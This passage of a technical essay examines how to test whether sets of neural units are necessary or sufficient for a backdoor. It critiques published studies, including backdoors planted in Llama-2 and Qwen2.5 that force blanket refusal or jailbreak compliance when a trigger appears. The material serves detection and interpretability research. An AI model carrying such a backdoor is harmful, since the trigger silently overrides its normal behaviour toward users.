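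Local minimality can be misleading when adding components can hurt. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components, in which two identical outputs cancel when the network combines them. Removing any one component from a certain set of three stops the set from working, but removing a particular two together does not, because the third computes the answer alone. This cannot happen when adding components never hurts, and a single pass that drops every unnecessary component is then enough to find a subset-minimal set.

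No search method is likely to avoid the heavy computation in every network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies problems of this kind for fully connected networks. One problem is to find at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output on a single input. Many versions are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Keeping the network shallow does not make the problem easy, and many of the problems have no efficient method that guarantees even an approximate answer.

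Adolfi and colleagues also treat sufficiency, ablation and robustness as separate problems. They measure redundancy by robustness, which is whether the behaviour survives the loss of any set of neurons below a given size. They define a necessary circuit as the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share. The five-of-158 network has no such neurons, although it has many sets of neurons whose removal stops the attack.

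Quasi-minimal circuits are the exception, because a binary search finds one in a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. However, such a circuit may contain many superfluous neurons, so its size is not an isolation count.

These results describe the worst case, and the second-to-last layer of a classifier is easier than that. For one triggered picture, the target label's lead over a rival label j is

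lead = b_t − b_j + sum over i of (w_ti − w_ji) × aᵢ

where aᵢ is neuron i's activation, w_ti and w_ji are its weights to the two labels, and b_t and b_j are the constants. Removing the neurons with the largest positive terms first is the quickest way to eliminate the lead. Doing this for each of the 42 rivals and taking the smallest result gives the exact removal count for that picture. The difficulty returns when one set has to work for thousands of pictures at once, but ranking neurons by their average term would still be an improvement on ranking them by activation alone.

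The hitting-set rule can also limit the search. If an experimenter has found some small sets of units whose removal stops the attack, every sufficient set must contain at least one unit from each of them. The size of the smallest such hitting set is therefore a lower limit on the isolation count. Finding that set is itself NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation software can do it in practice.

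Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers without backdoors, using blocking sets of up to three components. No circuit they found was smaller than the lower limit on circuit size, and some matched it. The method would help little in the five-of-158 network, because the smallest removal set there has 154 members and a search that stopped at three would find nothing.

Proving that a circuit matches the network for every possible replacement value also takes a lot of computation. On traffic signs, Hadad and colleagues used zero ablation to find circuits of about 33 filters in 0.3 seconds, but only 38% of these circuits still matched the network when the removed filters took other possible values. Circuits proven to match for all possible values were hardly larger, at about 34 filters, but took 48 minutes each.

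A minimal set also holds only for the inputs used to find it. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a digit classifier that takes sixteen blocks of an image as input. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve its answers on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are needed to preserve them on every possible combination of block values. The blocks are input features rather than internal units, but the same caution applies to the five neurons. Images with more competing evidence than those in the test set could require a sixth.

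## Testing both claims on the same units and judging published results

Wang and colleagues kept about five neurons in one test and removed about 154 in the other, and they never activated either set on a clean picture. To compare the claims of necessity and sufficiency, an experimenter has to remove and stimulate the same set of units, on pictures that weren't used to choose them.

### A protocol for one set of units

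1. Split the pictures from non-target classes into a selection part and a test part, keeping each picture and its triggered copy together.
2. On the selection part, choose the layer, rank its units, and fix a series of nested sets, such as the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
3. Fix the thresholds, for example an attack success rate below 5% for removal and a conversion rate above 90% for stimulation.
4. For removal, take each triggered test picture, give the units in S the values they have on the clean copy, and count the target labels.
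5. For stimulation, take each clean test picture, give the units in S the values they have on the triggered copy, and count the target labels.
6. Repeat the removal test with zero ablation, and measure clean accuracy with the same units at zero.
7. Run the same steps on the controls described below.

In the earlier notation, step 4 measures the share of pictures with f(T(x); S := F_S(x)) = t, and step 5 measures the share with f(x; S := F_S(T(x))) = t. Step 6 checks for general damage, which step 4's replacement values cannot reveal.

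Choosing and testing units on the same pictures inflates the result. Suppose each of 512 units, when stimulated, converts 5% of clean pictures, and the experimenter picks the unit that converts the most in a sample of 100. If the units' results are independent, the chosen unit will appear to convert 12% or more about nine times in ten, but it will convert only 5% of new pictures.

The test part also has to be large enough for the threshold. If no attack succeeds, an experimenter needs at least 59 triggered pictures to be 95% confident that the true attack success rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

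### The four outcomes

| Removal stops the attack | Stimulation forces the target label | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The set carries the backdoor through this layer, though it may include bystanders or units that ordinary recognition also uses. |
| yes | no | The set is a needed part of a conjunction, or it consists of general-purpose units. |
| no | yes | Other units can replace the set, or it represents an ordinary feature of the target class. |
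| no | no | The set plays no part, is too small to matter alone, or is a backup that stays silent until another unit fails. |

The outcome depends on the size of the set as well as on what its units do. In the twenty-unit network, every trigger unit has the same role, yet all four outcomes occur as the set grows and the true label's score changes:

| Trigger units in S | True label scores 6 | True label scores 15 |
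|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | neither | neither |
| 5–6 | neither | removal only |
| 7–13 | stimulation only | removal only |
| 14–15 | both | removal only |
| 16–20 | both | both |

An experimenter who tested only ten units could therefore call them replaceable in one network and part of a conjunction in the other. Testing nested sets of units avoids this problem.

When only removal succeeds, comparing steps 4 and 6 helps separate the two readings. Suppose unit B is 1 on every picture, and the next layer needs both B and a trigger unit. Zeroing B stops the attack, but giving B its clean value changes nothing, because that value is also 1. B is a general-purpose unit. If giving the set its clean values also stops the attack, the trigger changed something the set carries. The experimenter can then add the next units in the ranking and repeat the stimulation. If the larger set forces the target label,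 the original set was too small to do so alone.

When only stimulation succeeds, the attack survives step 4, in which the units in S have clean values and the rest of the layer has triggered ones. If no connection bypasses the layer, this is the same run as stimulating every unit in the layer except S. The rest of the layer has therefore produced the target label without S, which is redundancy by definition.

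The ordinary-feature reading arises mainly when the experimenter activates units more strongly than the trigger does, as ABS did with the antler patterns. In step 5, a unit for antlers keeps its clean value and converts no inputs unless the trigger also activates it.

### Controls, including a backdoor with a known answer

The first control is a network trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. Units with the same number in the two networks do not correspond, so the experimenter has to repeat the ranking on the control network's units and take a set of the same size. Stimulating that set to imitate the trigger's effect shows how many pictures switch to the target class without a backdoor.

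Random sets of the same size as S are the usual control for removal. They are a weak control for stimulation when each unit is set to its own recorded level, because the trigger barely changes most units. A second version gives the random units the increases recorded in S, so that both sets receive equal stimulation. Mahdavi and colleagues used a stricter substitution in their simulated walking fly. The published circuit consists of three interneurons, the stimulated neuron and 144 motor neurons. Replacing the three interneurons with random neurons stopped the walking rhythm in all 32 test runs, but so did replacing any one of them with the neuron of the same type on the other side of the body. The equivalent for a backdoor is to replace each unit in S with the unit most like it on clean pictures.

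A third control uses the units that best distinguish clean pictures of the target class from other clean pictures. Setting them to their usual levels for that class tests the stimulation code, because it should force the target label. Removing them should leave the attack intact unless the backdoor depends on them.

None of these controls supplies a correct answer to compare with. A network with a hand-built backdoor can. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, altered the weights of trained networks directly instead of poisoning their training data. Their backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time, with a loss of about three points of clean accuracy or less. They also point out that a single neuron can compute AND, OR or NOT. For a small network containing one such neuron, the builder knows what each test should return:

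| Unit tested | Removal, clean value | Stimulation, triggered value |
|---|---|---|
| One of two inputs to an AND neuron | stops the attack | no effect |
| One of two inputs to an OR neuron | no effect | forces the target label |
| The AND or OR neuron itself | stops the attack | forces the target label |
| The input to a NOT neuron, which the trigger silences | stops the attack | forces the target label |

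The last row shows a common mistake. An experimenter who zeroes the silenced unit on triggered pictures and raises it on clean ones would find no effect in either test, even though the backdoor works entirely through that unit.

Hong and colleagues' full attacks alter many units in trained networks. A list of those units does not establish which units are necessary or sufficient for the backdoor, because some altered units may be redundant and unaltered units may pass on the trigger's signal. The builder would have to work that out from the weights.

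A known-answer test should also be about as large as the real problem. Mahdavi and colleagues compared two ways of searching for the smallest sufficient set. On invented systems of ten neurons, removing one neuron at a time found the exact answer in all 21 trials, while their own method, which removes neurons in groups, missed it in 11. In networks of 40 neurons with a hidden group of three, both methods kept all three, but removing one at a time stopped with 24 to 38 neurons left, and removing groups stopped with 7 to 20. Testing every neuron once used little of the budget in the small systems but much or all of it in the larger ones.

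### Lists based on the trigger's effect

Some papers identify backdoor units by how they respond to the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, by Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, describes backdoor neurons as those that respond strongly to the trigger and are therefore thought to be critical for the attack but less essential for normal predictions. Their measure for a neuron is

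TAC = average over x of [activation on T(x) − activation on x]

Zheng and colleagues averaged the size of the change, whereas this version averages the change with its sign. A neuron that the trigger silences gets a negative score, and increases on some pictures can cancel decreases on others.

Iwahana and colleagues ranked the neurons of the last hidden layer by this measure and calculated how much the top-ranked neurons overlapped with those selected by other defences. The neurons selected by Reconstructive Neuron Pruning overlapped well on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but poorly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Those selected by their own method, which estimates the changes without the trigger, overlapped well on all three datasets.

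High overlap shows that a defence can predict which neurons respond to a trigger it has never seen. Measuring overlap doesn't test necessity or sufficiency, because it involves no intervention on the neurons. A neuron in this layer could respond strongly to the trigger yet have the same weight for every label, and then removing or stimulating it would not change the answer.

The paper's removal results confirm that overlap is a poor guide. The figures are averages over six kinds of attack, each of which succeeded more than 97% of the time before removal.

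| Dataset | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: overlap | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: attack success | Pruning by the paper's own list: overlap | Pruning by the paper's own list: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | high | 62.65% | high | 46.02% |
| Traffic signs | high | 14.45% | high | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet | low | 11.24% | high | 16.84% |

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning worked best on TinyImageNet, where its overlap was lowest. It may have pruned more heavily there, since accuracy fell by more than eight points, compared with only 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Pruning by the paper's own list gave inconsistent results within CIFAR-10, reducing one attack's success rate to 0.32% but leaving another's at 87.60%.

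Another part of the method is closer to a stimulation test. For each class, the researchers calculate the smallest shift in the last hidden layer's activations that moves every available clean picture into that class. They prove that such a shift exists for every class under mild conditions, with or without a backdoor. The attacker's class stands out because its shift is unusually small. On CIFAR-10, the length of that shift was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the average over classes, whereas the shortest shift in a clean network was 1.48 below. A claim of sufficiency therefore means little unless the level of stimulation is reported and the result is compared with a clean network.

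### Backdoor Attribution

The recent studies that use both ablation and stimulation are mostly about language models, so they apply to image classifiers only by analogy. In these studies, the attack success rate is the share of prompts that produce the attacker's chosen output.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in each of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. One changes a news article's label from "World" to "Sports", one makes the model refuse every request, and one makes it comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak). The units in this study are attention heads.

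They first averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. They then substituted that average on clean prompts, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the attacker's output. The ranking therefore comes from a stimulation experiment on single heads.

The researchers selected the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total. To remove them, they set the heads to zero on triggered prompts. They also summed the 32 averages into one vector and, at a single layer, added it to the model's running total of activity on clean prompts or subtracted it on triggered ones.

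| Model and backdoor | Triggered, no intervention | Triggered, 32 heads at zero | Triggered, vector subtracted | Clean, vector added | Clean, random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 9.68% | 1.61% | 48.39% | 1.94% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 69.53% | 4.69% | 66.02% | 1.25% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.78% | 3.52% | 0.39% | 85.16% | 6.71% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.94% | 30.65% | 0% | 100% | 0.65% |
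| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 90.62% | 25.00% | 48.05% | 3.59% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.91% | 54.30% | 55.86% | 26.56% | 0.63% |

The abstract and the conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both state that ablating about 3% of heads is enough to reduce attack success by over 90%. This holds in two of the six cases, the label and jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2. In the other four, attack success fell by 9% to 67% of its original value. Attack success fell below a 5% threshold in only one case. The claim that the vector raises attack success to about 100% on clean prompts also holds in only one of the six cases.

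Removal and addition used the same 32 heads, but adding the vector is not the same as activating those heads. The heads are in different layers, while adding the vector inserts their combined output at a single layer. For the jailbreak in Llama-2, adding the vector worked best at layer 5 and subtracting it worked best at layer 16. The averages also include the heads' normal contribution, because Yu and colleagues did not subtract the heads' output on clean prompts.

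Different interventions on the same heads can give very different results. In the Llama-2 refusal backdoor, zeroing the 32 heads left attack success at 69.53%, while subtracting their summed output at one layer left it at 4.69%. Subtraction can also cancel similar signals from other heads, which zeroing cannot. To test sufficiency on the same units, one would set all 32 heads at once to their average triggered values while running clean prompts, then count how often the model produces the attacker's output.

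If we accept the vector as a substitute for that test and use loose thresholds of below 10% for removal and above 50% for addition, the six cases cover all four outcomes. The Llama-2 jailbreak backdoor passes both tests, and the Llama-2 news-label backdoor passes only removal. The Llama-2 refusal backdoor and the Qwen2.5 news-label backdoor pass only addition, which is what redundancy would produce. The other two pass neither. Lowering the addition threshold to 45% would change two of these verdicts.

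The news-label percentages are all multiples of 1/62, except for the random-vector figures, which are averages over ten random sets of heads. The percentages therefore probably come from 62 prompts, so the 9.68% would be six successes. The table gives the result at whichever layer worked best, which favours the vector. But Yu and colleagues gave the random vectors the same advantage, and none of those averaged more than 6.71%, so the vector's effect is real.

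A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reports an independent reproduction of the refusal backdoors. According to the post, the original study tested the backdoor on prompts also used to train it. On new prompts, zeroing 32 heads left attack success at 65.23% for Llama-2 and 74.22% for Qwen2.5. Removal therefore worked slightly better on new prompts, but most attacks still succeeded.

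The reproduction also showed that the standard measure misses some refusals, because it recognises only the exact refusal sentence. After 32 heads were removed from Llama-2, 58 of 256 answers began with a variation such as "We are sorry", and these counted as failed attacks. When the author counted every refusal, the attack success rate was about 99%, so removing the heads had almost no effect on the attack. Zeroing heads also damaged answers to ordinary prompts, and in Qwen2.5 the damage began with the second head.

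The vector also looked less effective. At the best layer for Llama-2, subtracting it restored good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, compared with 65.63% without the trigger. Image classifiers avoid the problem of near-identical refusals because their labels are fixed, but studies of them still need the same second measurement of how many triggered pictures regain their true label.

### Other studies that remove and activate

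In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested detection, removal and stimulation separately. They used language models that continue an English prompt in French or German after a three-word Latin trigger. Their units are features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with samples of training text. The translation requests control for the target's own features, since a feature that also responds to them may simply represent French.

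Many features of the attention and MLP layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, yet ablating them rarely stopped the language switch and activating them rarely caused it. This is the most direct evidence that responding to the trigger doesn't show a unit to be necessary or sufficient for the behavior. Features of the model's running total had larger effects. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with extra triggered text in the autoencoder's training data, ablation lowered the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, and stimulation made up to 89% of clean prompts continue in French. A second type of autoencoder at the same layer also found perfect detectors, but with its features ablation lowered the rate by at most 6 points, and stimulation made at most 2% of clean prompts continue in French.

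The 79 and the 89 do not describe the same set of units. Antoun and colleagues ablated all the candidate features together but stimulated them one at a time, and the best scores in their summary can come from different autoencoders. They call a feature a causal handle if it passes either test, so a causal handle may not have passed both. Passing activity through an autoencoder distorts it, so as a baseline check they counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with every feature in place.

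Results from the same family of models support the general-purpose reading. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the heads that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. The overlap ratio was between 0.18 and 0.43, so if the two sets are equally large, they share between 31% and 60% of their heads. Removing the shared heads might both stop the backdoor and impair ordinary French.

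*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced whole modules with their average output on inputs without the trigger. It also replaced MLP modules with engineered substitutes to remove or insert backdoor mechanisms. Inserting a substitute shows that the substitute can produce the behaviour, but this is not evidence that the original units were sufficient.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) made single heads attend equally to every earlier position, and reports that attack success dropped by 38.2% to 60.2%. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the top head in the same base model with a similar trigger phrase, attack success stayed at 100%. The two backdoors came from different training runs, so the difference in results may not be due to the ablation method. Even in one network, the two results would not be comparable, because a head with uniform attention still passes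 on information, which could be misleading.

### What a report should state

Mahdavi and colleagues argue that readers can interpret a claim of sufficiency only if they know its baseline, tolerance and search budget. They use simulations to show what goes wrong when any of these is missing.

The baseline is the result with none of the searched units present. In the walking model, the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons alone failed in every run, so the three interneurons contributed. In the nerve cord model, the parts that were always kept were enough by themselves, so any circuit containing them would have looked sufficient. An isolation test needs the same check, with none of the tested units kept.

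An average can be within the tolerance even when individual results are far outside it. The walking circuit lost 0.017 of its score on average, within the allowed 0.05, but its worst run lost 0.332. Similarly, an attack success rate that averages 5% over nine equally common classes could be 45% for one class and zero for the other eight.

The evaluation budget matters because a search that stops early overstates the size of the smallest set. In the walking model, one method got down to 148 neurons within 97 evaluations in five of seven attempts, while another was still at 221 after 400. In a model of 2,488 neurons, two early searches found only one removable neuron, whatever the tolerance, because they ran out of evaluations.

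For a backdoor study, the following details would allow someone else to repeat both tests. The entries on the right are an invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Layer | last convolutional layer, 128 channels, no connections around it |
| Meaning of unit | one channel, with every position in its grid changed |
| Ranking | average size of the trigger's effect, on 500 selection pictures |
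| Replacement value | the channel's values on the same picture without the trigger; zero as a second run |
| Threshold | attack success below 5% after removal, above 90% under stimulation, on 1,000 test pictures, with rates for each class |
| Activation level | the channel's values on the triggered copy of the same picture |
| Baseline | both tests with no units changed, with 100 random sets of equal size, and on a clean network |
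| Search effort | nested sets of 1 to 64 channels in one ranking, then one pass restoring channels singly; smaller sets may exist |
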